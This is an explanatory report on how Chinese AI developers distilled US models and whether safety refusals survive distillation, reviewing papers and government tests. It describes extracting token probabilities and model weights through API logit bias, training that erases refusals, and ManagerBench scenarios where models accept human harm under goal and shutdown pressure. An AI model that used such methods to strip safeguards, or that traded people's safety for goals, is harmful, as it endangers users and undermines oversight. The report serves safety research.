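Chinese researchers have described some of this work openly. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and AsiaOne carried its report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, a university team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write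 training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their outputs to train competing models.

China's government rejects the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In private talks in July, Chinese officials also defended the practice but said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual property theft.

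Sources disagree about how much the followers depend on American outputs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of the other factors. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides a little evidence of dependence. It cites a person familiar with Z.AI's plans who said that better defences against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship. Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November.

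### What the followers collected

The followers mostly wanted to copy skills. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (working through a task in many steps). The agencies also list mathematics for Moonshot, customer-service dialogue for Alibaba, and legal work, writing and question answering for DeepSeek. So the data probably includes a fair amount of ordinary assistant conversation, but nobody has reported a follower that tried to collect refusals of dangerous requests.

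According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was using Claude's text to give its models a disposition it had chosen.

Some of the data also contains reasoning. Providers of reasoning models often hide or summarise the text a model writes before its answer, and followers have tried to get around this. Anthropic describes prompts in which DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The resulting text is a reconstruction and may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer.

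Reasoning may be a worse source of safe behaviour than answers. DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with its external filter off. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that graders rated 58.0% of responses safe when they saw only the answer, and 35.0% when they also saw the reasoning. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that R1's reasoning was less safe than its answers on most of the benchmarks tested. A follower who trains on both would therefore copy some harmful material that the final answers leave out, though Claude's reasoning may differ from R1's.

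Followers also used Claude for purposes other than imitating its outputs. DeepSeek had it grade answers against a rubric to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The student model writes its own text in this setup, so Claude's attitude to harm can influence it only through the scores. Scores from a rubric for grading code would probably carry very little of that attitude.

### Which token probabilities the APIs return

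Anthropic describes the campaigns as collecting text, and its API has not offered token probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's and Google's APIs could return probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position for some models, but OpenAI's reasoning models generally returned none. This varies by model, so particular 2026 models may differ.

Until March 2024, OpenAI's API revealed more than its short list of top tokens suggested. Developers could add a bias b to the logit of any token they chose, and a large enough bias would push the token into the list. If its probability then appeared as p′, its original probability was

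p = p′ / ( p′ + e^b · (1 − p′) )

A follower could have used this to look up the probability of a refusal token on any prompt, however unlikely the token was. It could also have recovered the whole distribution by repeating the query for every token, though at great expense.

OpenAI closed this route mainly to protect its weights. A model computes its logits by multiplying an internal state vector, with perhaps a few thousand entries, by a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The lists of logits from different prompts can therefore vary in only as many independent directions as the vector has entries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used enough of these lists to count the directions, which gave the vector's size, and then recovered the matrix up to a linear transformation. This cost under $20 for two of OpenAI's older models. OpenAI and Google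 changed their APIs in response, and OpenAI's bias setting stopped affecting the probabilities the API returned.

A list of 20 tokens would still show many refusals, since a token with a probability of 2% will normally be on it. Such a list helps less with reasoning models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled several chains of reasoning for each prompt and several answers for each chain. The outcome varied much less once they fixed the reasoning, so the reasoning often determines whether the model refuses before the visible answer starts. If a provider hides the reasoning, a follower who sees probabilities only for the answer is often seeing them after the outcome has been determined.

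None of these limits apply to gpt-oss-20b, one of the teachers the agencies list for Moonshot. OpenAI published its weights, so anyone can compute its full logits. To train on them, Moonshot would probably still have had to match two different tokenizers, and the agencies do not say which method it used.

### Four ways to lose a safeguard

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks, but it offers no measurements. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, went further in an April 2026 memo, writing that distillation allows companies to deliberately strip out security protocols. Safeguards can be lost in several ways, most of which don't require intent, and access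 to the teacher's full logits would help with only some of them.

The simplest possibility is that the follower never asked for anything the teacher would refuse. Claude would refuse almost none of a million prompts about debugging. Logits would add little here because Claude's probability of refusing to fix a bug is close to zero. Hinton and colleagues' experiment, in which a small network learned about the digit 3 from very small probabilities, suggests that the follower's model might still learn something from them. But a follower who wanted refusals would do much better to send harmful prompts and keep the answers, which requires only text.

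A follower may also collect refusals and then discard them. When DeepSeek built R1's training data, it sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. The same filter would remove every refusal from an API teacher's output, since a refusal doesn't solve the problem. Logits would recover some of the lost information on borderline prompts, where some compliant answers pass the filter. But if the teacher refuses every time, no answer passes, and the filtered data contains neither the prompt nor its logits.

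Other safeguards were never part of the teacher. Many providers run classifiers that screen requests and answers from outside the model, and such a system-level safeguard is not in the weights. DeepSeek's official service, for example, checks conversations against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to a second model for review. With this system on, R1 scored 89.3% on HarmBench, and without it 35.0%. (DeepSeek puts much of R1's weakness on this test down to copyright, such as requests for song lyrics. Across six benchmarks the average fell only from 95.0% to 85.9%.)

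Full logits would not transfer a classifier, and training on them could make the copy less safe. They would reflect the model's behavior before any answers are blocked, and the model may comply considerably more readily at that stage.

A classifier can still affect what the student knows, because the follower can't train on blocked answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than its general benchmark scores suggest because Claude's classifiers kept advanced offensive material out of its training data. This is conjecture, and Moonshot may have put less effort into the subject. If it is right, the classifier made the student less capable of hacking without making it less willing to help with it.

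Finally, the follower's own later training can weaken refusals the student already had, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Controlled experiments have shown this effect for training on text. Matching the teacher's logits once, early on, would not prevent it. The follower would have to match them again afterwards, or keep matching them during the later training, on prompts that call for refusals.

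Anthropic's claim is nearly true by definition for classifiers. For refusals trained into Claude itself, it is a reasonable guess when the training data is mostly code and agent work, but we can infer less from it about the follower's finished product, because the follower can add its own safety training. Full logits would make the most difference where filtering removes refusals to borderline prompts, which is only a small part of the problem.

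### DeepSeek's own students

DeepSeek has also acted as a teacher, releasing six small models distilled from R1 in January 2025. They were built on Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek had R1's weights and could have trained the students on its logits, but it fine-tuned them on about 800,000 text samples instead, possibly because R1's tokenizer differs from those of Qwen and Llama. It did not apply reinforcement learning to the students afterwards, so they are a fairly clean example of output imitation.

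According to DeepSeek's breakdown, about 75% of its 800,000 supervised samples, which it also used to train R1, are mathematics and code. Another 22% are general material such as writing, translation and role-play. The breakdown has no separate category for safety, but the samples may still include some refusals because DeepSeek reused part of an earlier model's training data.

DeepSeek generated the reasoning samples with a version of R1 from before its second round of reinforcement learning. It rewarded R1 for harmlessness only in that second round, using a reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, so the students could not have learned the results of that training from the samples. Logits from the same early version would not have reflected that training either.

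Zhou and colleagues compared the largest student with R1 and with Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek started from. The table gives the percentage of responses that counted as safe.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | After distillation | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (requests that break laws or company policies) | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Code interpreter (running harmful code) | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
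| Spear phishing (deceiving a target over several messages) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student became less safe on all four tests, although Llama's safety score on phishing was already near the minimum. On AirBench and the code test, the student scored below both Llama and its teacher, R1. If it had only moved towards R1, its scores should have fallen between the two. This fits Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that the fine-tuning damaged Llama's existing safety training without replacing it with R1's. However, the student fully refused more of the safe prompts in one test than Llama did (4.4% compared with 2.4%).

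*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six students in Chinese, with more mixed results. After distillation, four of the six were less accurate at recognising risky content, by up to 9.8 points. But the share of harmful answers to risky questions also fell in four. For the 70B model it fell from 6.9% to 3.5%, while the refusal rate rose from 52.5% to 55.1%. So the 70B student did worse than Llama in Zhou and colleagues' tests but better on these two measures in Chinese. DeepSeek's samples included a lot of Chinese text, which might account for part of the difference.

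The choice of "before" models is also a problem. Zhang and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, used versions of Qwen and Llama already tuned to follow instructions. That is right for the 70B student, since Meta released Llama 3.3 only in tuned form. But Yamaguchi and colleagues list the starting points of two smaller students as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the names of the untuned base models. Those had little safety training to lose. The distilled 8B model nevertheless refused 59% of the risky Chinese questions, and it probably learned much of this from its training text.

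Yamaguchi and colleagues found a more direct sign of inheritance. They gave the 8B student a request for help with identity theft and set the first sentence of its reasoning. The student refused in all 15 trials when that sentence began with someone asking the model how to commit the crime, but almost always complied when it began with the model trying to work out how someone might commit it. The sentences had broadly the same effect on the 7B Qwen student, which had the same teacher but came from a different model family. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that both students picked up the association from R1's writing.

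Restoring safety did not take much data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its students on about 50,000 samples that mixed safety instructions with ordinary reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18 points on average, with no significant loss of reasoning ability. The content of the training answers also matters. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that asking R1 to consider safety was not enough to produce good training answers. Students trained on those answers could still overthink and behave inconsistently, so the researchers had to target both problems in the prompt.

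### Independent tests of followers' flagships

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the followers' recent flagships, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used known tricks to get round its refusals. It refused none of the 10 tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

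In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. They also described the gap in ability that The Decoder set out to explain. K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of the 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest US models did so in 20 on average.

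The GLM-5.2 results are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Anthropic's claim, that distillation can strip out many protections entirely. According to the agencies, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and its model still refused most clearly malicious requests. But the results do not show where those refusals came from. The model could have learned them from an American model's outputs, or Z.AI could have trained them in separately.

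The weaknesses are equally hard to trace. In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the US models with their classifiers on and GLM-5.2 with none, to match how people would use each model. That is a sensible way to compare products, but part of the difference could come from the classifiers, which no form of distillation would have copied. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), by an independent researcher, tests the model with and without its provider's filter. But the unfiltered runs also had reasoning turned off and used a different host, so the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect.

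To show that distillation caused a weakness, a tester would need two versions of the same model, one trained with the American models' outputs and one without. Only the developer could make both, and no follower has published such a pair. The developers have also disclosed too little about their safety training for outsiders to estimate its effect. A model that helps with exploits may have lost a refusal during distillation, or its developer may never have wanted it to refuse.

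### From a flagship to its small variants

A follower that has trained its flagship on an American model's text has access to all the flagship's logits and can use them to train small models, as Alibaba did for the small versions of Qwen3. Qwen3 came out in spring 2025, before the distillation that the agencies attribute to Alibaba in late 2025, so it is an inference that later Qwen models went through both steps. Something similar may apply to Kimi K3, which Shao and colleagues list among the families that finish their training with on-policy distillation.

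The second step can pass on only what the first one preserved. Suppose Claude refuses a certain kind of borderline request 2% of the time, but a follower's flagship refuses it only 0.1% of the time because of how the follower filtered its training data. A small model trained on the flagship's full logits will learn the 0.1% rate quite accurately, but nothing in those logits shows that Claude's rate was 2%. If the follower gives the flagship good safety training before the second step, the small models can learn the resulting refusals just as accurately, including ones that Claude's text never supplied.

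Yamaguchi and colleagues' results suggest that this inheritance happens. Qwen3-8B had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it refused more readily than DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students, which learned from text alone. Qwen3-8B had access to logits, but it also had a different teacher and different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logits.

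## Refusals learned or lost through sampled answers

Followers have not published comparisons of a student before and after it trains on a teacher's text, but several research groups have made them with small models. In 2023, students that imitated ChatGPT's text became less toxic. In most later experiments, students trained on a teacher's text became easier to misuse. The difference seems to depend on what the training text contained and on whether the student already refused some requests before training on it.

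### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. These students were base models with no earlier training as assistants, and the largest training set had 150 million tokens.

The students mostly copied ChatGPT's manner, although crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA used a list 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards, compared with 83% for ChatGPT when asked again. But on a test of questions about Wikipedia topics, the 13B student's accuracy fell from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Training instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs of the same kind as the test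 raised the score to 27%. So imitation could pass on some knowledge, but only on subjects that the training text covered well.

Safety carried over to the students more like style than like knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues gave the students RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit offensive text from models. Students trained on more imitation data wrote less toxic continuations. The researchers say the students had learned to abstain, as ChatGPT does. They concluded that a developer with a strong base model could copy another company's safety style instead of paying people to write training examples.

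A refusal should be fairly easy to copy this way because it is short, usually opens with one of a few stock phrases, and requires no knowledge beyond recognising the kind of request. However, the test measured offensive language, which is quite different from helping with a cyberattack. The training conversations came from ordinary users, so they presumably included some refusals, which a follower's collection of coding prompts would mostly lack. The students also started with no assistant training, so they had almost no refusals to lose.

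### A student trained on harmless medical questions

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, studied a student whose training prompts gave the teacher no reason to refuse. The teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical model, and the student was Meta's LLaMA-3 8B. They sent Meditron 48,000 questions from public medical question sets, decoded its answers greedily, and trained the student on a random 25,000 of them. They used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed.

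They then gave each model 50 harmful medical requests in ten categories, including self-harm, drug misuse and forged documents. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. For a larger test, they had another model generate 5,000 more harmful prompts.

| Model | Unsafe replies, 50 prompts | Answered instead of refusing, 50 prompts | Unsafe replies, 5,000 prompts |
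|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 14% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B before training | 46% | 78% | 47.7% |
| LLaMA-3 8B after training | 86% | 94% | 65.3% |

The student became less safe than its teacher, and less safe than it had been before this training, on both sets of prompts. This took little data. A student trained on 5,000 answers gave unsafe replies to 76% of the 50 prompts, and one trained on 10,000 reached 86%. A student trained on only 1,000 answers from a single question set reached 68%.

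Jahan and Sun conclude that skills transfer and safety does not. Their evidence is weaker for the skills than for the loss of safety, because they measured how similar the models' answers were, not whether the answers were medically correct. On one standard measure of similarity in meaning, the trained student's answers were less similar to Meditron's (0.42) than untrained LLaMA's were (0.50).

The teacher's figures are also hard to reconcile. Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 7 of the 50 requests, yet Llama Guard labelled 33 of its replies (66%) unsafe. At least 26 replies must have counted as both a refusal and unsafe. Some may have been half-refusals, such as Meditron's reply that faking a heart attack was possible but unethical. Each question may also have influenced Llama Guard's label as much as the reply to it did. Either way, the 66% figure probably overstates how much help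 Meditron gave.

The student may have picked up some of its unsafe behaviour from Meditron. Llama Guard classified the two models' replies the same way on 40 of the 50 prompts, and the student had exactly ten more unsafe replies, so it must have been unsafe on every prompt where Meditron was, and on ten others. But imitation can't explain the result of the larger test, where the teacher and the untrained student gave unsafe replies at nearly the same rate and the trained student's rate was 16 points above the higher of the two.

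Jahan and Sun did not train another copy of LLaMA on the same questions with answers from a different source, so it is unclear whether Meditron's text caused the damage or any 25,000 harmless answers would have done the same.

### Failing to inherit refusals and erasing them

A student can end up unsafe because it never learned its teacher's refusals or because training erased its own. In the first case, its rate of unsafe answers stays roughly the same, and more information about the teacher, such as its answers to harmful prompts or its logits on them, could help. In the second case, the rate rises even when the teacher is very safe. To prevent this, the developer has to preserve the student's existing behaviour while it learns something else.

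A model can lose refusals without learning from a teacher model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of harmless instructions. Both models became less safe, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's decline was uneven across categories of harm. People wrote Dolly's answers, so the decline after training on Dolly can't have come from imitating another model.

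As the gradient for output imitation implies, each harmless example makes the student slightly less likely to refuse. A single update has little effect on replies to harmless prompts, which the student would have answered anyway. But the same weights also produce its replies to harmful prompts, and a training set with no refusals has no examples to counteract the change.

Harmless text does not always do this. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, using an identical copy of each student as its teacher. On 100 harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies went from 1% to 2% for Llama and from 4% to 6% for Qwen, differences of one and two replies. (When the researchers first weakened the teacher's refusals, its harmless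 answers could make the student less safe.)

A student trained on text like its own has little to learn, so the updates are small. Jahan and Sun's student had to learn to write like another model, and it trained on at least 25 times as many examples. Either difference could explain why one student kept its refusals and the other didn't.

The same student can also inherit some refusals and lose others. Zhang and colleagues broke down refusals by subject in China Unicom's tests of DeepSeek's distilled models. The 70B student refused 81% of questions in the category "violation of values", up from 72% for the Llama model it started from. On questions about discrimination, its refusal rate fell from 26% to 20%. R1's text may have taught the student to refuse more in the first category while the training weakened its refusals in the second. Most of this change is not visible in the overall refusal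 rate.

Researchers do not always separate a student's failure to inherit safety constraints from the loss of constraints it already had. *DART* (2026), which trains models to judge when people from different demographic groups should be treated differently, reports that the student gained reasoning ability but failed to acquire the constraints that keep outputs safe. It suggests that distillation passes on explicit task knowledge but loses implicit constraints. However, a student that had lost its own constraints could produce the same unsafe answers.

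### Training on the teacher's refusals

A natural remedy is to send the teacher harmful prompts and train the student on its refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, hoping to make small models safer in languages other than English. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini 28,190 prompts in ten languages, designed to draw out unsafe answers, and trained three students on its responses with LoRA. They could not use logits because o1-mini does not expose them.

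The test had 3,150 different prompts, also in ten languages, six of which were not in the training set. GPT-4o judged the answers. o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time, a lower rate than any of the students had before training.

| Student | Unsafe before | Unsafe after (range over repeated runs) | Unsafe after training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% (11.7–13.9%) | 5.9% |
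| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% (18.8–21.6%) | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% (8.2–8.9%) | 4.0% |

Gemma's rate of unsafe answers roughly quadrupled, and Qwen's rose by about half. Llama's change was not statistically significant, since three of its four runs ended slightly below the starting rate. In those runs it gave more incoherent or irrelevant answers, and its share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71%. Gemma is a fairly clear case of erasure. Llama did not inherit its teacher's refusals, but it did not become much easier to jailbreak either.

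The damage also appeared in larger models and without LoRA. The rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B-Chat, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B. When the researchers trained all the weights of the smallest Gemma instead of using LoRA, its rate rose to 19.8%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes, which may have compounded one another. One is that the students amplified flaws in o1-mini's own behaviour. Its 3.1% failure rate on the test prompts cannot alone account for the result, since a perfect copy of o1-mini would have been safer than any of the students was before training. The nearest evidence about the training answers is a classification by another model, which put 9.7% of them in a leftover category of harmful, irrelevant and ambiguous replies. Even if all of those were harmful and the students produced harmful answers at the same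 rate on the test, that rate would be only about half of Gemma's. Earlier research on gender bias found that a student can exaggerate its teacher's flaws, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not test directly whether that happened here.

They also blame o1-mini's more nuanced answers. The classifier labelled 57.2% of the training answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject at some length. When asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, o1-mini explained why his policies could not be separated from his crimes. After training, Gemma answered the same question by listing Hitler's ideas that had appealed to Germans. Gemma may have learned to discuss the subject without learning the judgment that made o1-mini's answer acceptable.

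To test this explanation, the researchers trained new students on only the simple refusals. Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, so sampled text can teach refusals to a student that already refuses some requests. Part of the gain could come from refusing more requests of every kind, although both models still answered most questions on a maths test.

But this experiment removed the leftover category along with the boundary answers, so it can't show whether nuanced answers or harmful ones had reduced safety. It also cut the training set by 43% and included no comparison with a random set of the same size. Gemma's results are harder still to explain, because it became less safe even when trained only on direct refusals. Neither the teacher's nuance nor its occasional failures can easily account for that.

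The remaining explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites what a model knew before. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Llama student's score fell from 70% to 63%, Gemma's from 61% to 53% and Qwen's from 92% to 87%. Forgetting could explain why Gemma lost refusals even when trained on good data. But when Llama and Qwen trained on simple refusals, their maths scores fell about as far as before while their safety improved. Forgetting probably contributed, but it does not by itself determine whether safety improves or worsens.

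Part of Qwen's increase may come from greater fluency. Its rate of unsafe answers rose most, from 8.0% to 14.1%, in the three languages with the least training data (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). In Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training set, it gave fewer unusable answers after training and more unsafe ones. Before training, it had avoided some unsafe answers in those languages only because it could not write a coherent reply.

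### Adding the teacher's logits

The medical and multilingual students saw only text. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that adding logits is not enough to protect a student's refusals. Half of the students' loss came from predicting the reference answers in Dolly, and the other half was the forward KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities. The students were tuned 2B and 3B models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each with a larger teacher from its own family.

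The researchers tested whether the format of the training examples matters. Chat models normally receive each message inside a chat template, a set of special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. One group of students trained on Dolly in this format, and another on the same material as plain text. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student complied with when tested in the chat format. SORRY-Bench is a set of requests that a model should refuse, spread over 44 categories.

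| Student and test | Before | Text and logits, plain format | Text and logits, chat format | Text only, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
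| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

In the chat format, every student became more compliant on both tests, so access to the teacher's logits did not preserve refusals. The logits did not consistently make things worse either, since students trained on the text alone did slightly worse in three of the six comparisons and better in the other three. Most of Gemma's large loss on SORRY-Bench also appears when it trains without a teacher.

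This is roughly the expected result of training on harmless prompts, which a safe teacher almost never refuses. The teacher's logits and the reference answers both train the student to answer.

The teachers may also have been poor examples of refusal. Budathoki and colleagues describe them as fine-tuned, and the Qwen teacher complied with 38.8% of SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than its student did at the start. They don't give a rate for the Gemma teacher used in distillation, but in a separate run, fine-tuning the same 9B Gemma in the chat format raised its compliance from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the teacher was fine-tuned similarly, its student's 51.4% compliance could partly reflect accurate copying. The study therefore shows that access to logits does not guarantee safety, but it does not show that distillation would fail to preserve refusals if the teacher's own were intact.

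The researchers also gave the teacher and the student different formats. They conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, but an interaction between the two formats fits their numbers better. Gemma complied with 51.4% of SORRY-Bench requests when both models used the chat format, but with only 18.3% when the student used the chat format and the teacher used plain text. After training on the same text in the chat format without a teacher, Gemma had complied with 53.2%. The plain-format teacher's probabilities therefore seem to have counteracted most of the damage, perhaps only by keeping the student from learning the task properly. Task scores for the mismatched students would help settle this, but the researchers published only safety results for this comparison.

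Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in plain text to protect refusals, for developers who put safety first. This improved Gemma's answers less than chat-format training did. Its score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to only 23.6, compared with 30.2 after chat-format training. The protection also depends on the format of the test. With plain-text prompts, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before training. The corresponding Qwen student went from 44.9% to 57.7%, a larger increase than for the Qwen student trained in the chat format. Plain-text training seems to have damaged refusals mainly under plain-text prompts, which the chat-format test didn't cover. This may be acceptable for a company that controls the format of every request, but anyone who downloads an open model can choose the format.

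Measurements inside the models suggest that the chat-format students lost refusals they already had. Chat models tend to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently along one direction in their activations, called the refusal direction. After chat-format training, Gemma's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original (1 means unchanged), and the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along it had halved. After plain-format training, the similarity was 0.99. These measurements used chat-format prompts, so they may have missed damage in plain text, as the safety tests did.

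*To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous study cited by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, found that distillation from text and from logits both weakened safety, and that logits did about 50% more damage. It links the weakened safety to the student's greater uncertainty when predicting tokens on safety tests. Logits are a stronger training signal than text, so with prompts unrelated to refusal they may move the student further from its starting point. Distillation methods designed to preserve refusals use different prompts, teachers or losses, so these results are weak evidence of how well those methods work.

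### Using an untuned base model as the student

In most of these experiments, the student was already a tuned assistant, so its final refusal rate reflects both the refusals it learned and those it lost. An untuned base model has few refusals to lose, so if it refuses harmful requests after training, it almost certainly learned to do so from the training text. The students that imitated ChatGPT are one example. DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students, for which Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training, are probably another.

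Recent base models may refuse a few requests without further training, because the web text they were trained on includes chatbots' refusals. Base models also make the unsafe rate harder to interpret, because they often ignore a question or continue it as if it were part of a document, and a classifier will usually count that as safe. Once the model has learned to answer questions, it can answer harmful ones too, so its unsafe rate rises even if it refuses as often as before.

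This may have happened in the medical experiment. Jahan and Sun call their starting model "untuned", and it refused only 11 of the 50 harmful requests, which would fit a base model. After training it refused 3. Refusals fell by 8 but unsafe replies rose by 20, so at least 12 of the additional unsafe replies must have another cause, most likely that the student had become better at answering medical questions. If so, the student rarely refused after training mostly because the training text contained few or no refusals for it to learn from.

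A cleaner experiment would start from the base and tuned versions of the same model and train each on two sets of a teacher's answers, one with refusals and one without. Training the base model on the set with refusals would show how much refusal behavior a student can inherit, and training the tuned model on the set without them would show how much it loses. Repeating all four runs with the teacher's logits would show whether logits help a student gain or keep refusals. Counting refusals, harmful answers and unusable answers separately would prevent a student that had only become more fluent from being mistaken for one that had lost its refusals.

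## A teacher's attitude to harm carried by ordinary answers

Researchers can separate what a student inherits from what training erases by training two copies of the student on the same questions, with answers from two teachers that differ in only one disposition. General damage from the training should affect both copies, so a difference between them points to the teachers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) did this with answers to science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Their teachers differed in their willingness to let people come to harm in order to meet a goal.

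### Making and testing the teachers

To make the two teachers, Tang and Yen had Claude Fable 5 write 22 short first-person scenarios, each with a harm-avoiding and a harm-accepting ending. In one, a change has a two percent chance of injuring someone, and the speaker either holds the change until the risk is gone or treats two percent as low enough to go ahead. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B toward the harm-avoiding endings and another toward the harm-accepting ones.

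They used latent adversarial training. At each step, the training program searched for a small change to the model's internal activations that made the opposite ending more likely, then adjusted the weights so that the model would still give the intended ending. This should make the tendency harder to remove than ordinary training on 22 sentences would.

In a pilot, the model learned to agree or disagree with personality statements instead. Tang and Yen dropped that design because a control model, trained on unrelated statements in the same format, showed 59–68% of the same shift. The final study also has a control teacher, trained on 22 neutral choices such as recording distances in metres or feet.

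*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests for this disposition. A model manages an operation, such as a farm or a bank, and must choose between an option that meets its goal but harms people and one that avoids the harm but performs worse. The scenarios push it toward the harmful option. The harm is statistically small and hard to trace, competitors already accept it, and the model risks being shut down if it misses its targets. In a parallel control set, the only harm is to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

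Harm avoidance is the percentage of human-harm scenarios in which the model picks the harmless option. Control pragmatism is the percentage of control scenarios in which it picks the option that meets the goal. Control pragmatism shows whether a model is protecting people or just avoiding anything described as damage. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 96% for harm avoidance and 13% for control pragmatism. GPT-4o scored 44% for harm avoidance and 97% for control pragmatism.

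Unmodified Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of the scenarios. The harm-accepting version did so in 24.9%, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the control in 48.6%, so the harm-accepting version accounts for most of the difference between the two teachers. Both teachers' scores for knowledge, instruction following and refusing harmful requests hardly changed.

### From correct answers to choices about harm

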